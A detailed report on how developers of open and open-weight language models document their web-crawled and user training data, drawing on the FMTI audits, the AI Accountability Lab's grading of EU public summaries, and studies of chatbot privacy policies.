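Outsiders who examined published corpora have found problems that the developers' descriptions did not reveal. An early example is C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl. Its developers removed pages that contained any word from a public list of obscenities, which also removed harmless text from LGBTQIA+ communities, as Baack recounts. A reader could have suspected this from the rule, but confirming it required looking at the removed pages.

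According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), Dodge and colleagues, who audited C4, stressed that developers should document what they exclude and which domains the text comes from. Elazar and colleagues later examined several corpora, including C4 and the Pile, to see which domains the text came from and whether it included test questions or personal data.

Language labels can also be unreliable. When the Latxa team ran its own language check on text labeled as Basque in HPLT, a large multilingual web corpus, it discarded about a third. If the check was right, a developer who trusted the original labels would have overstated the amount of Basque text from this source by half.

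Newer audits cover more recent crawls. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) examines 11 open Chinese corpora and Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. For each year, it samples 1% of the Chinese text in the February crawl, about 10 gigabytes. A sample like this can reveal widespread problems, but it will miss most small sites. Researchers can only audit data they can get, which rules out DeepSeek-V4's web text.

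### What developers could still recover

A developer that kept each page's address and snapshot can recover much of the missing information. In the datasheet for the first Dolma, Ai2 (2023) explained that users can match document IDs to Common Crawl's files to get the original HTML. They can then look for an author's name, a date or a licence. *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a more recent corpus, includes the address, crawl date, archive record and source file for each document, so keeping these details is practical even at large scale. If a developer deleted them, it would have to search the archive for the text, and exact matches would fail if it had cut any lines or passages.

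A developer that never logged its removals can also recover the reasons for them if it still has its code and settings, because the same rules applied to the same text give the same result. Ai2's filtering run for Dolma 3 cost about $11,300 in computing time, and repeating a run of that size would cost a similar amount. The developer could also find the addresses of the discarded copies by computing the hashes again.

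Other facts are impossible to reconstruct. The man on the gardening forum used a nickname, so better logging would not have given the developer his name. Many pages never had a date or a licence. Nobody can calculate what share of the web a snapshot covers, because even Common Crawl's staff don't know how big the web is. If the archived copy lacks something, a developer may not be able to check the live page, because it may no longer exist. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* describes an attempt to re-download files from old crawls as a reminder of "how much of the old internet is now dead". Sources that are still online may have changed, and Hohensinner and colleagues note that earlier versions can become inaccessible. Data can also be lost by accident. Ai2 could not rule out that the first *Dolma* was missing a negligible part of its Common Crawl data because of network failures.

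## What do technical reports and model cards say about web data?

Most developers of open-weight models publish the size of their training data but very little about where it came from. The best evidence is an October 2026 audit by Islam and Zaman of the technical reports, model cards and code repositories for 41 model releases from 17 families. Of these, 27 are open-weight and the other 14 are more or less fully open.

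The audit uses 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a Stanford-led project that rates AI developers on what they disclose. Seven cover how the developer acquired its data, three cover processing, and five cover properties such as size and language. The other nine are mostly about computing power and training methods. The audit counts only information about pretraining, so developers get no credit for describing their post-training data.

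ChatGPT found the relevant passages and proposed the scores. One author then checked every score against the documents, and the other rechecked them all. The second author could see the first one's decisions, so the audit doesn't measure how often two people working independently would agree. Both may have missed evidence that ChatGPT failed to find.

The open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 criteria on average, and the fully open ones met 16.07. The two groups don't overlap at all. The best open-weight releases, Llama 1 and the first Falcon models, scored 10, while the lowest fully open score was 14. The criteria most relevant to web data gave these results:

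| Criterion | What the developer has to publish | Open-weight (of 27) | Fully open (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | Total amount, to one significant figure | 23 | 14 |
| Processing methods | Every step that changed the content | 10 | 14 |
| Acquisition methods | Every route, such as public datasets, crawling or licences | 5 | 14 |
| Language composition | Share of each language above 1%, and how the developer identified it | 2 | 0 |
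| Public datasets | The five largest | 1 | 8 |
| Crawling | The crawler's name and how sites can opt out | 0 | 1 |
| Domain composition | Shares of the main kinds of content, such as news or social media | 0 | 3 |

Microsoft's Phi 4, from December 2024, is the newest of the five open-weight releases that met the acquisition criterion. Llama 1, from 2023, is the only one that met the criterion on public datasets.

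The fully open releases also did badly on composition. A researcher could count the languages in their data, but that takes time and computing power, and the result may not match what the developer would have reported. Islam and Zaman therefore distinguish data that people can analyse for themselves from an explicit account of that data.

### What counts as disclosure

A developer gets the point only if it meets the whole requirement, so it can score zero even after disclosing useful information. Meta described a language detector for Llama 3.1 that covers 176 languages, but it scored zero for language composition because it did not publish each language's share. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, one of the company records behind the FMTI, says the documentation of DeepSeek's first language model mentions "self-collected data respecting robots.txt". That meets about half of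 the crawling criterion, but DeepSeek didn't name its crawler, and the model scored zero on crawling in the audit.

Developers also score zero on a criterion they don't address, even if they had nothing to disclose. A developer that trained on no licensed text, for example, can earn that point only by saying so. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records that IBM got an FMTI point for user data by stating that it doesn't train its Granite models on customers' prompts. The rule is sensible because readers can't tell from silence whether a company had nothing to report or chose not to report it.

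Nearly all the fully open releases scored on the four criteria about user data and licensed data, while almost no open-weight releases did. This is probably because the developers of the fully open releases used neither kind of data and made that clear. These four criteria account for about 3.7 of the 10.9 points between the two groups' averages.

Another two points of the gap come from the criteria on training code and on data that others can replicate. All 14 fully open releases met both, and no open-weight release met either. This is partly true by definition, because the audit sorted the releases into groups by the availability of code and data. Islam and Zaman acknowledge this and warn against reading the difference as an effect of openness itself. Without these six criteria, a gap of about five points remains, much of it from the criteria on processing and acquisition.

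The audit normally required a technical report, which excludes some of the worst-documented releases, so the average for all open-weight models may be lower than 5.19. But it also leaves out Granite, whose developer has the highest FMTI score so far. When a developer documented several versions together, the audit gave the group credit for a criterion if any one of them met it.

### What newer releases leave out

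In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell eleven times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Llama is a good example of what readers can lose. Meta's report on Llama 1 named seven sources and gave the share of each:

- Common Crawl: 67%
- C4: 15%
- GitHub, Wikipedia and books: 4.5% each
- arXiv, a repository of scientific papers: 2.5%
- Stack Exchange: 2%

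C4 also comes from Common Crawl, so a reader could work out that 82% of the training mixture came from one web archive. For Llama 2, Meta said only that the data was a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares again, but for four broad categories that could each include web pages: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

The total scores for these three releases were 10, 6 and 8. The rise from 6 to 8 came from a fuller description of data processing and hardware. On the seven acquisition criteria, the scores fell from 2 to 1 to 0. Readers of the Llama 3.1 report can therefore learn a lot about how Meta filtered its text, but much less about where the text came from than readers of the first report could.

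DeepSeek's decline was steadier. Its first three releases in the audit each scored 6, followed by 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. With V3, the company lost both of its points for data processing and gained one for hardware, which it lost with V3.2. V4-Flash lost the point given for stating which earlier model, if any, it was derived from. The three remaining points are for data size, training stages and training objectives.

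The audit gives credit for older documents when a developer explicitly states that they still apply. DeepSeek's statement that V4 builds on V3's data adds little to V4's score, because V3's only point for data was for disclosing its size. A lower score doesn't mean that a company withdrew any information.

Gains and losses can also cancel out in the totals. Olmo 3 scored 17, the same as OLMo 2, but Ai2 gained points for crawling, domain composition and hardware and lost three others, two of them for details of the computing it used. These changes help readers interested in web text but make it harder to estimate the energy used in training.

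### Naming the crawler

Olmo 3 is the only one of the 41 releases that met the crawling criterion. This result is a limited measure of openness about web data, because the criterion covers only the crawler's name and how websites can refuse it, including whether the crawler follows robots.txt. A developer could meet it without disclosing how many pages the crawler fetched, from which sites or when, or anything else about the contents of its web data.

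A developer that uses Common Crawl can also meet this criterion very easily. The FMTI's sample answer just names Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and links to instructions for blocking it. The 13 other fully open releases presumably lacked a sentence like this. Their readers lose little, because anyone who knows that the text came from Common Crawl can look up the crawler. The omission matters more for an open-weight model whose developer names no archive, because site owners don't know which crawler to block or look for in their visitor logs. The audit's worked examples are all about Llama, so they don't show which statement earned Olmo 3 its point.

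*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates companies rather than individual releases. It scored 13 developers on 100 criteria, based on each company's flagship model as of May 2025. On average, the companies met 31% of the criteria on data acquisition and 15% of those on data properties, the lowest result for any major topic. Overall scores varied widely among companies with open-weight flagships. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81 out of 100, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30.

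IBM and Meta received the point for crawling, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. IBM wrote that it "often" uses the name IBMCrawlerBot, which leaves open whether it also uses other names. Someone asked for the name of DeepSeek's crawler on the company's GitHub page, but Stanford CRFM found no reply.

Meta's point comes from a help page for website owners, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. The page names a crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, explains how to block it and lists training AI models as one of its uses. Site owners can't learn from the page whether Meta used what the crawler collected for Llama 4, the model under review. The audit by Islam and Zaman is stricter. It accepts only evidence about the pretraining of the release in question, so naming a crawler isn't enough unless readers can connect it to that release. None of the audit's three Llama entries got a point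 for crawling.

IBM and Meta also prepared their own reports for the FMTI, whereas its researchers compiled the reports on Alibaba and DeepSeek from public documents. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average. On 59% of the criteria about data, computing and other inputs, only these companies scored at all. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies disclosing information that outsiders could not have found or would have struggled to find. More open companies may also be more willing to take part. Still, some developers clearly had information that they were willing to publish when asked a specific question but had not put where readers would easily find it.

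### The wording in five releases

The differences are clearest in the developers' own wording. Inkling, the newest of the five models below, is an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the main passages of its training data documentation. The wording for Qwen 3, Alibaba's 2025 flagship, comes from Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*.

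| Release | Published size of the data | Description of the web data |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 4.51 trillion tokens of web text | 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, with counts after most filters |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 32 trillion tokens | "Web pages", without templated or mass-generated ones |
| Llama 4 | About 22 or 40 trillion tokens, depending on the version | "publicly available" data, alongside licensed data and data from Meta's own products |
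| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion tokens | None in the main list, which covers coding, science, reasoning, books, multilingual and synthetic text |
| Inkling | 45 trillion tokens, including images, audio and video | "publicly available content obtained from the open internet and publicly accessible data repositories" |

If the operator of the gardening forum wants to know whether these models learned from its pages, they can, for Olmo 3, search the released data for the forum's address and read about the filters that may have removed it. The search is a useful test, although finding nothing wouldn't settle the question because of deduplication.

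The DeepSeek-V4 report gives the operator almost no useful information about web data, but DeepSeek disclosed more in the supplementary material to its *Nature* article on R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The supplement states that V3's pretraining data came exclusively from plain web pages and e-books. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. This information may partly apply to V4, but few people who download V4 would think to look for it in the supplement to an article about another model.

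Meta's phrase for Llama 4 could refer to text from Common Crawl, from the company's own crawler or from datasets that others compiled. Meta has not published a technical report for Llama 4, only the model card and a few general pages. The card separates public, licensed and in-house data but doesn't give the share of each. On this basis, Stanford CRFM gave Meta the point for acquisition methods but not the one for public datasets.

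The Qwen 3 report lists its training data mainly by subject, which doesn't reveal how Alibaba got it. The list doesn't make clear whether Alibaba used web pages, although it would be hard to collect 36 trillion tokens without them. Alibaba also extracted trillions of tokens from "PDF-like documents" without explaining where those came from.

According to the same report, Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by field, educational value, safety and other attributes, and used the labels to choose its training mixture. The company could therefore have published a breakdown by subject with very little extra work. The labels would not have given it a list of websites, but it is hard to blame the size of the data for the lack of any breakdown.

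Inkling's documentation is the least informative of the five. Apart from the sentence in the table, Thinking Machines writes that some of the content is in the public domain, that some may be under intellectual property protection, and that certain datasets came from third parties. These statements would be true of almost any large model. A reader can't tell whether the company ran a crawler, used Common Crawl or did both. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the document, which is even shorter than the model card that links to it.

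Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, a closed model, in June 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. Its technical paper nevertheless describes the web data in more detail than the documents for DeepSeek-V4, Llama 4, Qwen 3 or Inkling. According to the passages that Willison quotes, most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawl of about 1.2 trillion pages, of which 794 billion remained after filtering. Microsoft blocked adult and piracy sites and removed domains with a lot of AI-generated text. It also used 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, the number left after filtering and deduplication.

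These details start around page 80 of the paper. In the announcement, Microsoft described the training data as "clean and commercially licensed". Willison at first wondered whether the company had avoided using an unlicensed copy of the web, but he corrected his post after reading the paper.

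## How complete are the EU public summaries of open models?

Few providers of open models name the websites they scraped, and every summary with full marks for transparency about scraped data comes from a provider that reported using no scraped data. The main evidence comes from a grading scheme in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which first applied it to five summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. The lab continues to grade new summaries and publishes the results in an online tracker.

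### How the study scores a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues split the European Commission's template into 242 questions, which they call metrics. Forty-six are about scraped data, 14 are about user data, and 30 are about the document itself, such as how easy it is to find. The rest cover other parts of the template.

Each metric counts towards one of two scores. Transparency measures whether the provider gives the required information clearly, completely, consistently and correctly. Usefulness measures whether people can access the information and understand it well enough to act on it. An evaluator gives each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies that by a weight between 1 and 25. A section's score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available. Grades run from A+ (95% or more) to F (less than 25%). A C means that the document is not transparent or useful and has major limitations.

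In *Methodology* by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), the weights for scraped data add up to 566 points and those for user data to 88, so a provider can describe its user data badly without much effect on its overall grade. Four metrics cover whether the list of domains exists and whether it is accurate, easy to access and readable, and each has the maximum weight of 25. Five metrics on the names of crawlers have a weight of 15 each. User data has a lower total partly because the template requires much less information about it.

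A provider can comply with the law and still score below 100%, because the scheme treats optional information as mandatory to reward providers that go beyond the minimum. For example, one metric gives credit for listing the addresses of individual works, which the Commission decided not to require.

A high score for correctness is also weak evidence that a summary is accurate, because the evaluators can't inspect the training data of most models and assume that an answer is true unless something in the summary contradicts it. For each of the first five summaries, one person assigned the scores and then checked them with a second person. They recorded no disagreements, but they did not score independently, so it is unclear how far another pair of evaluators would have agreed with them.

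### The first five summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from six prominent companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none. Open Future, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, had already criticised three major providers for releasing new models without summaries after signing a code of practice that commits them to the duty. A wider search turned up four summaries, all from smaller organisations:

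- SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face
- Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss AI Initiative
- Bielik v3, a Polish model from the open collaboration project SpeakLeash
- Bria 3.2, an image model from the company Bria AI

They also graded a file called "Data Summary" that Microsoft published next to its Phi-4 model. The file's structure closely resembled the template's, although Microsoft did not describe it as an EU summary. Each pair of figures in the table gives transparency first, then usefulness.

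| Model | Scraped data | User data | Public datasets | Overall grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100%, N/A | 100%, N/A | 100%, 100% | A, A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, N/A | 100%, N/A | B+, A |
| SmolLM3 | 100%, N/A | 100%, N/A | 96%, 100% | B+, B+ |
| Bielik v3 | 84%, 51% | 100%, N/A | 87%, 100% | B+, C+ |
| Phi-4 | 0%, 0% | 0%, N/A | 4%, 0% | D, F |

"N/A" means the evaluators considered the score not applicable. The usefulness of the scraped-data sections for Bria and Phi-4 is also N/A in the study's detailed score cards, but 100% and 0% in its main table. N/A makes more sense for Bria, which trained its model only on licensed data.

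Bielik is the only one of the five models whose developer reported and described scraped data. SpeakLeash writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that its crawler, Speakleash, ran from November 2022 to May 2025 and was designed to follow robots.txt. The crawler collected Polish text from public-sector websites and from forums on topics such as cars, electronics and gardening.

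In the field for domain names, however, SpeakLeash says its sources are described by "functional categories rather than disclosed individually". Someone who runs a Polish gardening forum can therefore learn that the crawler visited forums like theirs, but not whether it visited theirs. SpeakLeash evidently has the names, because it writes that it chose the forums as dedicated targets, reviewed their terms of service and logged its decisions about which sources to include. If it counts as a small company, the template does not require it to list more than 1,000 domains.

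Bielik scored 83.78% for transparency and 51.46% for usefulness on scraped data. The published weights imply that the missing list accounts for five-sixths of the transparency points it lost and all of the usefulness points. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Bielik v3 11B Instruct* (2026), Bielik lost the remaining transparency points because the field on the crawler's purpose contained irrelevant information.

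Phi-4 got zero for a different reason. Microsoft left out the questions on user data and gave few details about anything else. It answered one question about its data sources only by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The low grades reflect how little information the document contains. They aren't evidence that Microsoft missed a deadline, because it released Phi-4 in December 2024 and so probably has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary.

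### Why an empty section can get full marks

SmolLM3 and Apertus got 100% on scraped data because their developers reported none. If a provider answers "no" to the question about crawlers, the evaluators drop the metrics that no longer apply. SmolLM3's score seems to depend on just two of the 46 metrics, namely whether Hugging Face answered the question and whether the answer was accurate. Because evaluators normally assume answers are accurate, a provider that wrongly answered "no" could also get 100%.

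Dropping these metrics is reasonable, since a provider shouldn't lose points for not describing data it doesn't have. But it means readers can't use the percentage to compare how well two providers described their scraped data. Hugging Face had nothing to describe under this heading and got 100%, while SpeakLeash described several years of crawling and got 84%.

SmolLM3 and Apertus were both trained on a great deal of web text. Their developers took this text from datasets compiled by others, so they reported it under public datasets. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026), Apertus was trained mainly on educational and other web pages from datasets such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Edu and FineWeb-2, along with code and mathematics.

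The answer to one question can change how much of a summary is filled in, as the summary for the next version of Apertus shows. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports about 17 trillion tokens of text, mostly from web documents in more than 1,000 languages. Several of the text datasets, including FineWeb-2 and DCLM-Edu, are the same as for the first version. This time, however, the institute answered "yes" to the question about crawlers and left out the rest of the section.

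The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) reports that the score for transparency about scraped data fell from 100% to 2.35%, and that the score for usefulness was 0%. The overall grades were C and C+, compared with A and A+ for the first version. It isn't clear whether the "yes" meant that the institute ran a crawler for the new version or referred to the crawlers behind the public datasets. If it referred to those crawlers, readers would have lost no information, because the other section names all the datasets.

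The scores in the same evaluation aren't always consistent. The institute answered "yes" to the question about synthetic data and gave no details there either, but the lab gave that section 100%. By December, the lab had raised the scores for scraped data to 80% for transparency and 100% for usefulness, and the overall grades to B+ and A+. Either the institute had filled in the missing fields or the lab had changed its assessment. One section's score is therefore weak evidence, especially for readers who haven't opened the summary.

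### Eighty summaries by December 2026

The number of summaries grew quickly once the AI Office could enforce the rules. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began. On December 2, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, of which the lab had graded 64. Twelve of the 16 ungraded summaries were for Microsoft models, some of them several years old. By then, all six companies that had published nothing in January had at least one summary. The lab also cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether providers' summaries comply with the law.

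Only 13 of the 64 graded summaries have a B+ or better for transparency, and none of these comes from a big technology company. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives separate scores for each section. These scores vary widely among open models, as this selection shows, again with transparency first in each pair.

| Model | Provider | Scraped data | User data | Public datasets | Overall grades |
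|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | 100%, N/A | 100%, N/A | 100%, 100% | A+, A+ |
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | 88%, 100% | 100%, N/A | 100%, 100% | A, A+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 83%, 51% | 100%, N/A | 92%, 100% | B+, C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | 65%, 100% | 100%, N/A | 69%, 100% | B, C+ |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 56%, 39% | 100%, N/A | 54%, 100% | C+, C+ |
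| Gemma 4 | Google | 64%, 39% | 45%, 50% | 6%, 0% | C+, C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 40%, 39% | 72%, 50% | 47%, 44% | C, C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 0%, 0% | 100%, N/A | 54%, 44% | D+, D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 0%, N/A | 0%, N/A | 3%, 0% | D, F |

The only summary with an A+ for both transparency and usefulness covers Baguettotron and Monad, from the French company Pleias, and its section on scraped data is marked N/A for usefulness. The same is true of all ten summaries that scored 100% for transparency about scraped data. Among the others, Pleias 1.0 has the highest transparency score for this section, at 88%. A summary can therefore score well without avoiding scraped data, but the lab has not yet given full marks to any description of it.

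Similarly, 28 of the 64 summaries score 100% for transparency on user data, with usefulness marked as not applicable. These scores mostly reflect a "no" to both questions about user data, so they don't measure how well the provider would have described such data.

Phi 4 Reasoning Vision, a newer Microsoft model, got 100% for transparency on both scraped data and user data but only 42% on public datasets, so readers need to look beyond these two sections. The lab scored the usefulness of DeepSeek-V4's scraped data section and gave it no credit, rather than marking it N/A, apparently because it thought DeepSeek should have filled in the section.

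The tracker also lists 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary but for which it couldn't find one. They include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which came out three days after the duty began, and several of IBM's Granite 4 models. IBM's inclusion is surprising, given its record transparency score on the FMTI.

The list of missing summaries is preliminary. Some of these summaries may exist where the lab hasn't looked, since providers often publish them far from the model. The tracker also doesn't mention Olmo 3, K2-Horizon or any Qwen model, and it may omit others. The 80 summaries found and 46 listed as missing therefore don't give a reliable compliance rate for open models or for the whole industry.

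### The August faults in three summaries

By August, the AI Accountability Lab had identified common problems in the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used, that no provider lists the websites it crawled, and that some, including Mistral, don't name their crawlers. It also criticises vague wording and documents that are hard to find. The summaries for Bielik, Apertus 1.5 and Gemma 4 have some, but not all, of these faults.

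SpeakLeash links to Common Crawl's home page, which covers more than a hundred snapshots. It says it used "fixed temporal snapshots" of large datasets where applicable but doesn't identify them. It also links to FineWeb-2, FineWeb-Edu and other collections made largely from Common Crawl, so readers can't tell how much text it took directly from the archive. The Swiss institute is more specific, naming each web dataset with a link, licence and short description, and it says it filtered them further. Readers can at least search the right collections for pages that might have been used.

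Google names no public datasets for Gemma 4, its family of open-weight models. In the field for large datasets, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) mentions only data from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It lists the same four sectors in the fields for the types of text, the content crawled and the most relevant domains. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026), Google lost points mainly for giving such general answers where the template requires details. The lab also found that the summary was almost identical to the one for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model. Google may have used similar data for both models, but the summary gives people who chose Gemma for its openness no more information about the data than Gemini's users get.

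The three providers also differ in how they identify their crawlers. SpeakLeash gives a name that a forum's operator could look for in old visitor logs, if the crawler used that name. The Swiss institute's July summary gives no name. Google links to a general list of its crawlers without specifying which ones collected data for Gemma, so a website owner can't tell which of Google's visits were relevant. The field for the crawlers' purpose lists building search indexes, "other product specific crawls" and analysis, but not training AI models.

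The collection dates that providers do give are another problem. SpeakLeash reports that it last acquired training data in May 2025, but elsewhere in the form it says its public datasets cover data acquired up to November 2025. The lab gave the summary 100% for consistency, so it either missed this contradiction or didn't count it. For Gemma 4, Google gives the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, instead of the first and last months of crawling. Google was almost certainly still adding training data after the cut-off, because it trained Gemma 4 on text generated by Gemini 3 models, the first of which came out in November 2025.

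Vague wording can make it impossible to tell what a provider did. In August, the lab cited Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content. Google similarly writes that its processing "may also involve" removing harmful material, which would be true whether or not it removed any from Gemma's training data. SpeakLeash and the Swiss institute mostly describe what they did, although outsiders would still have to rely on SpeakLeash's account of its own crawl.

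Some models' summaries have become easier to find. SpeakLeash links to its summary from Bielik's model card, and the Swiss institute put its own next to the weights. People have to give their contact details to open that copy, but anyone can read another on GitHub. Google keeps the summary for Gemma 4 on a separate transparency site, so someone who downloads the model from Hugging Face could easily miss it.

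The most persistent fault is the lack of domain lists. None of these three summaries has one, and the December scores suggest that most others don't either. Under the published weights, a summary without a list can get at most 51% for usefulness on scraped data. Of the 51 summaries scored on this, 47 are at or below that limit. The other four (Pleias 1.0, Apertus 1.5, Nemotron 3 and Adobe's Firefly) all have 100%. Their providers may have published lists that satisfied the lab, or the lab may have decided that the requirement didn't apply to them.

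## What do developers say about data from their own users?

Research institutes and small companies that release open models usually have no consumer product, so they can fully describe their user data by stating that they have none. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Tencent also release open-weight models, but they run chatbots, and some also run social networks or other large services. They have much more to explain, and they rarely say which products' users supplied data for a given model. Meta came closest with Llama 4, whose model card names three products that supplied user data but doesn't give the amount from each.

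### When "none" is enough

The providers of SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik v3 and the Pleias models probably all answered "no" to the template's questions on user data. That answer is less informative from a university group with no app than from Hugging Face, where many people upload models and datasets, or from IBM, which sells mainly to businesses. A customer who puts confidential plans into a prompt would want to know whether IBM trains Granite on them, because anyone, including competitors, can download the model.

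A developer's statement that it did not train on user data is complete only if it covers every stage of training. Islam and Zaman audited only pretraining, so a developer could earn their point for user data and still train on chats in post-training. The EU template covers both stages, but its questions cover only the provider's own users, and a model can also be trained on data from other companies' users.

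### How a message and a post can reach a model

Suppose the man from the gardening forum asks a chatbot how to dig with a bad back, and the next day posts publicly on a social network about what worked. Both texts could end up in training data in several ways, which the template puts under different headings.

| Route | The chat message | The social-media post | Template heading |
|---|---|---|---|
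| Direct use of chats | The chatbot's developer trains on it | Not applicable | User data (2.4) |
| Data from another product | Not applicable | The network's owner trains its own model on it | User data (2.4) |
| Released dataset | Someone publishes a collection of chats | Someone publishes a collection of posts | Public datasets (2.1) |
| Web crawl | A crawler finds it if he shares the chat on a public page | A crawler finds the public post | 2.1, 2.2 or 2.3, depending on who ran the crawl |
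| Licence | The chatbot company supplies its chats to another developer | The network supplies its posts to another developer | Private datasets (2.2) |
| Another model's output | A model that learned from it writes new training text | A model that learned from it writes new training text | Synthetic data (2.5) |

A provider could truthfully answer "no" to both questions on user data if the man's words arrived by any of the last four routes.

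WildChat is a released dataset of ChatGPT conversations that helped Ai2 choose web pages for Olmo 3. Its compilers gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Most developers who train on WildChat would report it as a public dataset. They might not have to name it, because a collection of a million conversations would need to average 300,000 tokens per conversation to pass the template's 3% threshold among 10 trillion tokens of public text. How Ai2 should classify the chats is less clear, because some of WildChat's compilers worked there.

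Chats can also reach the open web. OpenAI made users' shared chats available to search engines, then removed the feature after public criticism, as King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) recount in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. Amazon also made shared chats from its Nova chatbot available to search engines, without the user's name. A web crawler might collect such a page, and the developer using the crawl would have no particular reason to classify it as anything but web text.

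Licences are harder to trace because the public often learns about them from the press. King and colleagues point to reports that Google licensed posts from Reddit, although Google's privacy policies did not mention licensed data. According to Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek writes that it gets proprietary datasets from third parties "through legally signed agreements", but it doesn't name the third parties. By accepting the social network's terms, the man might have agreed to such a deal without knowing which developers would receive his post.

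A model's output can carry information from its users. Google trained Gemma 4 partly on text that Gemini 3 models had written, and Google's policies allow it to train on people's chats with Gemini. If a Gemini 3 model learned from those chats, it could pass on some of what it learned to Gemma. A single chat would probably leave no visible trace, but a pattern learned from thousands of similar chats might carry over. Google would report the generated text as synthetic data, while the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found on web pages would count as web data because DeepSeek hadn't generated them.

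The rules also leave out customer data that a provider uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. If a hospital pays a provider to adapt a model with messages from its patients, those messages don't belong in the summary for the general model. This is sensible, because the general model doesn't learn from them. But the hospital could also adapt an open-weight model itself and release the result. It would need its own summary only if it had changed the model enough to become the provider of a new one. People who download an adapted model may therefore find no EU summary that covers the chats used to adapt it.

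### What the privacy policies allow

Companies disclose most of what they say about chats in their privacy policies. King and colleagues at Stanford University studied 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed links to more specific ones, and created accounts to find further notices inside the chatbots. They coded the documents by hand, and a second team member checked each person's work.

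They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, but the evidence is weaker for some companies. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the Nova app, and their table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". Google and Meta wrote only that they *could* use chats for training. King and colleagues take such wording to mean that a company does train on chats unless it explicitly denies it. That is a sensible assumption for a user deciding what to type, but a policy that allows training on chats doesn't prove that any particular model was trained on them.

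Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all let users opt out of having their chats used for training. Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but it announced in August 2025 that it would make training the default. King and colleagues could not find a clear way to opt out at Meta. They list an opt-out for Google in their table, but in their text they report no clear way to opt out. Google and OpenAI also offered temporary chats, which they don't use for training. Google deletes these after 3 days and OpenAI after 30 days.

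Few users are likely to change these settings. King and colleagues criticise OpenAI for labelling its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which could make people feel guilty about refusing. The companies generally exclude business customers' chats from training by default, whereas people using a personal account may have to opt out.

The companies also differ in which user data they train on. Only Microsoft stated that it removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses before training. It also excluded uploaded files, whereas Google wrote that it might train on them. Meta wrote that it uses posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not private messages. Four of the six companies appeared to train on data from children.

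Readers have to assemble these facts from many places. For OpenAI alone, King and colleagues needed six documents, including four pages of frequently asked questions. They left out model cards because ordinary users are unlikely to know about them. Their study therefore covers what companies tell people about a service, but not what they tell researchers about a model. It covers only American companies, so it also leaves out Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Tencent.

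### Naming the sources and telling the users

The 2025 FMTI gives developers one point for naming the five largest sources of user data for their flagship model, and another for explaining how users of those products learn that their data is used. The table shows whether each company got each point and the main evidence for the decision. Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Medium 3 are closed models, included for comparison.

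| Company and model | Sources named | Users told | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Statement that it doesn't train on customers' prompts |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | Model card and pages on privacy |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | Yes | Privacy links at sign-up and in the app |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | No | No | Qwen Chat's privacy policy |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | List of personal data the company collects |
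| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | No | Terms of service |

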